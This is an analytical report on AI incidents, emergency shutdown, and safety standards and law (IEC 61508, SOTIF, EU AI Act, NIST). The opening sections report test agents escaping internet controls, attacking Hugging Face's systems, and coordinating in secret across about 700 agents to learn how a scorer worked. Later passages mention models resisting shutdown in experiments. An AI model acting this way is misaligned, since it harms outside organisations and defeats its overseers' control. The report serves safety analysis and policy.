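In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was an internal research model. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

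*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a hack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Its main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

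The timeline draws on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 7 July | The period that OpenAI later defined as the incident begins |
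| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

Hugging Face's security team and its own security agents detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. They did not know who was behind it at the time. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week after it ended. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

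Revoking credentials can therefore stop an attack even if nobody knows where it comes from. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. The agents also accessed other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because the agents were running on OpenAI's systems, it was up to OpenAI to stop them, but OpenAI did not yet know that they needed to be stopped.

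Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, in the weeks before the incident, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI also claims in its technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is a judgement in hindsight by the company responsible, but if it is right, OpenAI had a working detector and wasn't using it where the risk was greatest. The company plans to monitor its research systems more closely, including the reasoning its models write out, and to set up a central team for responding to incidents.

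The outside investigation had limits too. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the period they studied, which began about two months after the behaviour first emerged.

### What the NCSC advises

On 20 August, the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents after several incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it.

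The NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, restrict its access, and run it in a sandbox isolated from other systems. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* adds that they should log what the agent does, make each action attributable to a specific system or user, and be able to shut the agent down quickly. OpenAI took a week to learn that the agents at Hugging Face were its own, and it might have found out much sooner if their actions had been attributable.

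DIGIT reports that the advice also covers an agent's instructions, which should state the goal, the permitted actions, and when the agent should stop and ask a person. During a long task, the software may lose an important restriction when it compresses earlier text to save space, so operators may need to repeat it. The NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone. An agent without permission to change account numbers still can't change them if compression removes the instruction not to.

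Someone also has to trigger the shutdown. The NCSC's earlier advice was to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who can stop it, and to make sure those people have the power and the incentive to intervene. Perez describes how this can fail even with a very simple machine. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later.

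### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez tried to answer this question using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. He resolved their disagreements using written rules and judged the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained.

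In 972 of these, or 80%, no stop occurred. That doesn't mean a stop was always unavailable:

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A stop occurred | 241 |
| Someone could have stopped the system but didn't | 340 |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the authority to require a stop | 506 |
| Someone would have had to build the technology first | 126 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58 and courts in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut off the system in the remaining 34.

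The technology to stop the system didn't exist in 30 of the 35 agent cases where a stop was possible but missing, compared with 71 of 538 such cases for the least autonomous systems. But Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, and only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, so the study is weak evidence about systems like the payment agent. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, but only two of Perez's 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop.

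The 80% figure also depends on how the database was compiled and what counts as a stop. Shutdowns that quietly prevent harm are rarely reported, so the database probably contains too few successes. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal after the harm is complete, but this rule is hard to apply. He counts Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe crash as a stop, although a woman had already died, but he does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one hit a child.

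The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed, he changed five. He also classified deepfakes spreading on online platforms as a legal gap. If the main obstacle is instead that no software can reliably screen them out, many of the 506 cases would move into the technical group. Moving them would weaken his conclusion that the law is usually what is missing, but it wouldn't change the number of systems that nobody stopped.

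Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven, including the EU AI Act, contain binding requirements about stopping, but none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails.

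### Should the law require an emergency shutoff?

Legislators have proposed several emergency shutoffs, or "kill switches". They differ mainly in who would decide to use them.

| Proposal | Who could order a shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials | Draft legislation in late November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Department of Homeland Security | Introduced in July 2026; not law by early October |
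| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The company that developed the model | Blocked from a fast-track vote on 16 September; not law by early October |

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026, he ordered a study of the idea. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order did not require a shutoff and gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to make recommendations.

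A California proposal would let the state halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut those systems down.

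Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation and wanted it passed before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

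The House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to halt or slow a model in an emergency. 24tv.ua's *Смертельна кнопка для нейромереж*, a Ukrainian report citing Politico, puts the thresholds for coverage at $500 million in annual revenue and $100 million in computing costs to train the model. The Senate bill would require a shutoff but leave its use to the developer. Its sponsor, John Kennedy, argues that people must be able to shut down a system that gets out of control. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected to the fast-track vote because a broad rule could reach search engines and medical software. A high threshold like the House bill's would partly address that objection, though prescription software might still run on a model the law covers.

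The case for requiring developers to have a shutdown mechanism is stronger than the case for giving any particular person the power to use it. Nobody can build one during an emergency, and a developer can't know that it works without testing it. A government power to use the mechanism matters only if the developer can't or won't act. In the Hugging Face incident, no official could have known whom to order to stop the agents until OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July, and OpenAI then moved to contain them itself. Faster reporting might have helped more. California's panel would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, although that wouldn't help while a company is unaware of its own incident.

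Shutting off a model also requires control of the computers it runs on. A developer can't switch off copies that other people have, and Perez notes that copying a model is quick.

The strongest objection is that a shutdown can itself do serious harm. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. People using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost access to it. Anthropic argued that the known way around the safeguards was narrow and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government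 should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The reasoning behind Chow's rule implies that even a small chance of catastrophe could justify such losses. A shutdown that cost users $100 million would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.1% chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster. California's panel asks for compelling evidence, a far stricter test. One reason to prefer it is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so a 0.1% threshold could justify shutting down almost any advanced model.

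If a model suddenly became unavailable, all its customers' agents would also be in the payment agent's position at once, and thousands of companies might have to reconcile half-finished work without the tool they normally use for it. The least restrictive order could sometimes block new tasks while letting current ones finish, or cut off only the dangerous tools. When the danger is too urgent for that, customers need a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model, such as a conventional program or staff who still know how to pay invoices by hand.

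## What do engineering traditions, standards and laws require?

Standards and laws increasingly require the makers of machine learning systems to detect failures, provide a safe state and let people intervene, but rarely specify how well any of this has to work. Most of the standards are voluntary. The EU's requirements for high-risk AI are binding, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. These documents also draw on engineering traditions with different explanations of what causes accidents, and a designer who follows only one can overlook failures that another would reveal.

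### Four traditions

Functional safety deals with harm caused by malfunctions. Its central standard is IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), which applies across industries. Engineers list the hazards and define a safety function for each, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. They then give each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The limit is ten times stricter at each higher level, so level 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that fails at random. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for developing it, which become stricter at higher levels.

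A car can hit someone even when every part works as designed, for instance because low sun has dazzled its camera. ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers such cases under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition, such as low sun, turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The remedy is to find the triggering conditions, then improve the function or restrict where it operates. Engineers can test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and they use simulation and long road trials to find others.

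Leveson traces accidents to inadequate control. Dobbe explains her view that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that investigators who look for a broken part or a careless operator tend to miss the organisation's role. A controller can be a program, a person or a company, and it acts on a model of the process it controls. When the model is wrong, the controller may take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. The remedy is to set constraints for the whole system and decide who enforces each one.

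This approach also covers harm without a physical accident. Dobbe applies it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Algorithms that sorted families by risk played a central part. He argues that the model of the process should have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health, which would have shown the need for safeguards such as a proper way to contest the accusation.

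In computer security, designers also face an opponent who searches for whatever they overlooked. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that includes fail-safe defaults, which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. Suppose an administrator forgets to list one employee in the rules for a payroll file. If the rules list who may open the file, an employee who should have access can't get in and soon complains. If they list who may not, the mistake lets in someone who should have been kept out, and nobody may ever notice.

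### One missed pedestrian, four explanations

Uber's software detected the woman killed in the Tempe crash as she pushed a bicycle across the road, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. An engineer from each tradition would explain her death differently.

| Tradition | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | No safety function was certain to brake for her. Uber's software suppressed hard braking for a second, and Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic brakes | Make emergency braking a safety function with an integrity level, and keep it switched on |
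| SOTIF | The software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it never predicted that she would keep walking | Keep the positions, test crossings like hers, and restrict where the car drives until it passes |
| System-theoretic safety | The software had a wrong model of her movements, the operator wasn't watching the road, and Uber had gone from two people per car to one | Change how the company supervises its cars as well as the software |
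| Computer security | The car kept its speed because it had recognised nothing in its path | Let the car keep its speed only where it has evidence that the road is clear |

Functional safety explains the wrong classification least well, because software that correctly implements a flawed design hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense. It is more useful for the fallback, because engineers know how to specify and test that the brakes respond, whatever triggers them. SOTIF fits the classification error much better, but it only helps if someone anticipates the dangerous situation or encounters it in testing. The system-theoretic account explains why nobody compensated for the software's mistake.

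The security remedy might have made the car slow down early, since its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But a refusal can do more harm on a road than in an office, because needless braking can cause a crash, whereas an employee who can't open a file loses a few minutes.

Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but the National Academies recommend that a system with imperfect sensors also act sensibly while it is uncertain. If a car's vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. It should also leave a very wide margin around anything unfamiliar that looks able to move.

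### How a safety case uses monitors and fallbacks

A safety case breaks the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Suppose a developer wants to claim that its cars will fail to stop for an undetected pedestrian less than once in 10 million hours. The case might rest on three claims:

1. The detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path at most once per 1,000 hours. The evidence comes from test drives and labelled recordings.
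2. The monitor notices 95% of those misses. The evidence comes from misses that nobody used to tune the monitor.
3. After an alarm, the car stops in time in 90% of cases. The evidence comes from calculations of stopping distance, measured delays and tests on a track.

Even if all three claims are true, the car fails to stop for 14.5% of the pedestrians its detector misses, the same share as in the earlier example of 100 failures with nobody to intervene. It therefore fails to stop about once every 6,900 hours, which is 1,450 times the target rate. To meet the target, the monitor and fallback together could let through only one in 10,000 of the detector's misses.

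If a safeguard passes n independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a car's safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 times, the developer would therefore need about 30,000 cases in which the detector missed a pedestrian, and the safeguard would have to stop the car in time in all of them. At one miss per 1,000 hours, collecting these cases on the road would take 30 million hours of driving.

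A proof can replace some of these tests. If engineers can prove that a backup controller stops the car from any state in the recoverable region, they don't need thousands of trials to show it. But the proof depends on the assumptions discussed earlier and doesn't show that the monitor will detect the pedestrian.

A learned component makes even the first claim hard to justify, because its error rate depends on what it encounters. Suppose a detector misses 0.01% of ordinary pedestrians but 5% of people pushing bicycles at night. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is pushing a bicycle at night, the detector misses about 0.015% of all pedestrians. On a route where one in 100 is doing so, the same detector misses about 0.06%, four times as many.

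This problem is worse for the monitor. The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own detector for novel inputs, and that a separate team collect the data to test the detector. Developers who find novel examples will usually want to train on them, but can hold some back for testing. The measured error rate is then valid only if those examples are representative of future novel inputs. The committee concludes that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

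Monitors for the operational design domain are easier to evaluate, because independent teams can list the ways a system might leave that domain and collect examples. But checking for fog or rain may require a learned vision system, which will also make mistakes.

Some of the evidence therefore has to come from operation. Suppose that, according to the cars' records, the monitor caught only seven of the first ten missed pedestrians. If it really caught 95% of them, it would catch seven or fewer out of ten only about 1% of the time. The developer should then withdraw the 95% claim and restrict the cars until it finds out why the monitor fell short.

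### What the newer standards say

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition dates from 2023, centres on the safety case. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its principal technical contributor. The standard calls for developers to link their claims to measurements they can track in use, as in the example of the ten missed pedestrians. The developer proposes and defends a minimum safety level for the vehicle, since the standard doesn't set one, and an independent assessor checks the argument.

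IEC 61508 dates from before the spread of deep learning, and it advises against using AI to correct faults at integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, explains how functional safety might accommodate AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that give the system the properties it needs.
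- In Class III, nobody has identified such methods.

A deep network that finds pedestrians would be in Class II at best. TR 5469 also describes arrangements much like the Simplex architecture and the filters that limit a controller's commands. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its committee began work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) connects functional safety and SOTIF. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by hardware errors, development mistakes, and what it calls output insufficiencies, where an AI component's answer isn't good enough although nothing has broken. It also covers measures to keep the AI safe during operation. A publicly available specification, or PAS, lets a committee publish guidance quickly, before it has the wider agreement that a full ISO standard needs.

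ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) addresses human override as part of controllability, the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how an AI system works. A controller has to be able to observe the system's state and move it to another one. The document also covers how control passes from the system to a person, what resources this uses and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. Drivers in takeover studies tend to struggle with these aspects of a transfer, but the document doesn't set a single maximum transfer time for all systems.

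The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. In it, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the operational design domain. The guidance is not law, but a company that ignores it may have difficulty getting a product approved. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which are more formal.

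The ISO, IEC and UL documents also generally bind a company only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to follow them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires anomaly detection, human override and safe stopping for high-risk systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system to monitor it with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies" and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

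Article 14 assigns anomaly detection to people and requires the provider to enable them to do it. It also says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram study described earlier. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

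For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the user of the system acts on it. As with paired monitors, the second check adds less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under the law.

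The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Under the article, technical redundancy may include "backup or fail-safe plans". A fail-safe plan is therefore one way to comply, but it is not required.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates as the regulation.

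| High-risk AI system | How the requirements apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | Articles 14 and 15 apply directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Articles 14 and 15 apply directly, with possible exceptions | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Section B | The Machinery Regulation will contain corresponding requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
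| Cars and aircraft, also in Section B | Through each sector's own rules | When those rules change |

Articles 14 and 15 therefore don't apply directly to a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, and until then the existing vehicle rules apply.

Machinery used to be in Section A. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the high-risk requirements would have applied to it directly but will now appear in the Machinery Regulation. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the industry body DIGITALEUROPE welcomes the change as an end to double assessment but complains that makers of medical devices still face overlapping rules. Those makers may get some relief, because the Commission can limit particular duties, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where a sector's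 law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases.

The amended Act also clarifies that a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A runtime monitor that uses AI to prevent injuries would fit this definition, so it may have to meet the same requirements as the model it checks. Software intended only for convenience or efficiency doesn't perform a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

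A system already on the market can be exempt from the new duties for some time. For example, a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the full requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off a major improvement to a weak monitor.

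### The NIST framework

The US has no general equivalent of these articles. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework's safety item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.6*, organisations should demonstrate that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Their safety metrics should also reflect real-time monitoring and response times for failures.

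Another item, Manage 2.4, concerns human override. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know that doing so is their responsibility. The framework sets no minimum for either item. NIST's *Manage* states that the agency is updating the framework, so the wording may change.

A law could make a voluntary framework binding by requiring companies to follow it, but the emergency-shutoff bills described earlier would instead create their own duties.

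### Who decides how well a safeguard must work?

Critics object that such duties require a mechanism without specifying how well it must work. A monitor can help people to detect anomalies whether it catches 10% of failures or 99%, and Article 14 doesn't specify which rate is good enough. It also doesn't specify how quickly a stop button must work, so one that takes a minute would still count. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find a similar gap in Article 15, which leaves the required level of robustness unclear. They look to technical standards and Commission guidelines to settle it.

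Defenders of the Act can reply that one law has to cover hiring software and surgical robots, and no single figure would suit both. A hiring program can stop for a day with little harm, while a robot that stops halfway through an operation may need a surgeon to take over within seconds, so the details should come from standards for each sector. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching duties such as oversight and robustness to how severe and uncertain the risks are.

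This reply works only if the standards set a level of safety. UL 4600 leaves that choice to the developer, and the EU postponed its deadlines partly because its standards were late. If a law relies on a standard that lets the company choose the level, the company sets its own target, although an assessor may reject it.

In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae propose a more exact kind of requirement, which specifies the test data in advance and sets a required performance for each set of conditions. In their example, 60% of driving takes place by day and 40% at night, and the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night. This averages 88% if pedestrians are spread in the same proportions. A model that recognised 98% by day and 73% at night would have the same average but fail the night requirement. The percentages only illustrate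 the method and are far too low for a real car.

Regulators have set figures for some outcomes and response times. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from first responders. Response times are easy to measure, but it is harder to show that vehicles meet the EU limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need about eight years without a death to show this with 95% confidence.

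A required detection rate for unfamiliar inputs would be even harder to enforce, because no test before deployment can show that the rate will hold for inputs nobody has seen. A more useful sector standard could limit how much harm the whole system may do and how long its fallback may take, and require the company to report every failure its monitor missed.

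## Why do some safety checklists leave safe failure out?

Several well-known lists of AI safety problems have no separate entry for safe failure, although most mention it under another heading. This is most likely because they are organized by cause or research topic, while safe failure is an outcome that depends on the whole system. The omission does little harm in a list of things to study, but it matters more in a checklist for approving a machine, because a team can tick the boxes for anomaly detection and human override even if the machine has no safe state to go to.

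### Six lists compared

Machine learning researchers wrote three of the lists compared here. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to save time (side effects) or shut its eyes to avoid seeing a mess (reward hacking). It might also need more supervision than people have time to give (scalable oversight), try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use factory methods in an office (distributional shift).

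*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives researchers a sheet of 15 questions about how their work affects existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover.

The other three lists are for organisations that build or use AI. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in 2020, a questionnaire companies can use to check their own systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, published the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for applications that use language models. The most recent is the NCSC's interim advice on AI agents from August 2026, as press reports describe it.

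In the table, "own item" means that the list has a heading, question or recommendation about the subject itself.

| List | Safe failure | Anomaly detection | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | In the text on distributional shift | In the same text, as a related research area | In the text on exploration and side effects |
| ALTAI, 2020 | Own item: tested fallback plans | Implied by a question about detecting harmful effects | Own item: a stop button or a procedure for aborting safely |
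| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | In the text, as something a detector can trigger | Own item, under monitoring | In the text on calibration |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | In the notes to question 3 | In the notes to question 3 | Implied by a question about reliance on people |
| OWASP, 2025 | In the advice on overloaded systems | In the same advice | In the advice on agents with too much freedom to act |
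| NCSC, 2026 | Implied by isolation and limits on access | Implied by logging | Own item: quick shutdown |

Six hand-picked lists can't show how common the omission is. But all of them cover safe failure at least partly, and the only one with a separate item for it, ALTAI, is for people responsible for a working system.

The 2022 sheet treats human override differently from the others. Its seventh question is whether an approach depends strongly on expert supervision or human reliability, and the notes cite a rule that any system that depends on human reliability is unreliable. Relying on a person to press a stop button would therefore count against a project, though Hendrycks and Mazeika say no single answer is decisive.

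### Research agendas are not checklists

A research agenda helps people decide what to study, so it may leave out a topic simply because the authors thought the problem was solved or that other people were better placed to work on it. A compliance checklist is for finding out whether a particular system is ready for use. An inspector should check that a car has seat belts, even though seat belts don't belong on a list of unsolved problems in car design.

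The research lists give general reasons for their scope. Amodei and colleagues wanted a few problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to the newest systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, say they focus on unsolved problems, and expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. The 2022 sheet is for assessing a piece of research, so it doesn't need to cover whether a particular machine can stop safely.

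None of these statements mentions safe failure, so any more specific explanation for its absence is an inference. Four seem worth testing.

### Did the authors want to avoid duplicates?

A checklist's author might reasonably leave out a separate heading for safe failure because it overlaps with other items. Under distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues want a model to know when it is performing badly, and ideally to respond with conservative actions or a request for human input, so that item already covers detection, fallback and human help. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a detector can trigger a fail-safe policy and also flag the case for a person.

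However, the lists include plenty of other items that overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their four areas as interconnected, and say that anomaly detection also helps catch cyberattacks and models that exploit flaws in their objectives. Hendrycks and Mazeika list honesty and transparency as separate research problems, although both could help expose a deceptive model.

The lists also differ on where safe failure belongs. The 2016 list puts it under distributional shift, the 2021 list puts it under anomaly detection, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) puts failing gracefully under robustness. If safe failure duplicated one of these topics, the lists would probably all place it under the same one. None of the three topics covers a robot that loses power while its model is working correctly.

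### Do the lists cover models and not whole systems?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out that the 2016 list sorts its problems by where the technical design process went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, been unable to check it often enough, or trained the system on poor data. This arrangement covers every cause of an accident but leaves out what happens afterwards. It also has no obvious place for the brakes, the power supply or the layout of the building, all of which affect whether a failure hurts someone.

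The same 2016 paper nevertheless contains a good example of an unsafe stop. To measure a robot's side effects, a designer might compare its behaviour with that of a robot that does nothing. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly ceasing to act may be "anything but passive" if the robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggest using a known safe policy for the comparison instead. Their point is about defining a penalty during training, but it would apply equally to designing a stop button.

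This explanation fits the later lists less well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 list defines safety more broadly than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. But "systemic" in the 2021 list refers mainly to cybersecurity and institutional decisions, so the list still leaves out the system around the model.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe safety as a property of a whole system of people and machines, and they include fail-safes among seven design principles, along with redundancy and least privilege. Yet their sheet has no separate item for safe failure and mentions fail-safes only in a long note about indirect influences on safety.

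### Is safe failure too hard to measure?

Researchers can test an anomaly detector on a public set of images and compare its AUROC with those of other detectors. But whether a failure is safe depends on the machine, the place and the people nearby. Researchers could use a simulated warehouse to count how many loads a robot drops on people after a fault, but the count would be of little use in judging a different robot, or the same robot in a hospital.

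Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a problem more tractable if it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are making progress on them. They rate 12 research problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability on a scale of one to three dots. Anomaly detection gets three dots for importance and two for each of the others. They also recommend that researchers report a safety metric, such as AUROC, and advice like this favours problems that already have a metric.

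But their list includes problems that scored low for tractability. Transparency, value clarification (building systems that can make original discoveries in moral philosophy) and cooperation between AI systems each got a single dot. So difficulty of measurement alone doesn't explain why safe failure is missing. That difficulty may explain why fewer researchers have worked on safe failure and asked for it to be included.

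### Has prevention had more attention than containment?

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) splits the handling of failure into robustness (how likely a system is to fail) and resiliency (whether it can fail safely). It then compares three research communities.

| Community | Main approach to failure |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Build a system whose goals match people's, so that it avoids failure; if it fails anyway, switch it off |
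| Fair machine learning | Expect some failures, and let people contest the system's decisions |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy, such as robotics and flight control | Make failures unlikely, and also design the system to survive them |

They conclude that AI safety research does not explicitly optimise for resilience. This is their interpretation of each community's methods and culture, not a count of papers, and it describes the field in 2021. It fits the history of the methods in this report. Much of the work on backup controllers and recoverable regions came from control engineering, so researchers listing machine learning problems may have seen it as belonging to another field.

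The kind of failure that worries a community also affects how much it can gain from containment. Hendrycks and Mazeika express risk as

hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

They don't intend the formula for exact calculation, but it shows that safe failure would count mostly toward the ability to cope. They say that if people lose control of a very powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, and the risk then has no limit. A researcher with this kind of failure in mind will naturally concentrate on preventing it. They measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, so each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth.

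Most failures of warehouse robots and diagnostic models are survivable, so the reasoning doesn't apply to them. Even for powerful systems, it doesn't rule out containing a failure before people lose control completely.

Of the four explanations, the focus on models best explains why the 2016 list leaves out safe failure, and the emphasis on prevention best explains why the 2022 sheet does. Both could apply to the 2021 list. A wish to avoid repetition probably contributed in all three cases, because their writers had already mentioned fallbacks elsewhere.

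### Should a checklist have a separate item?

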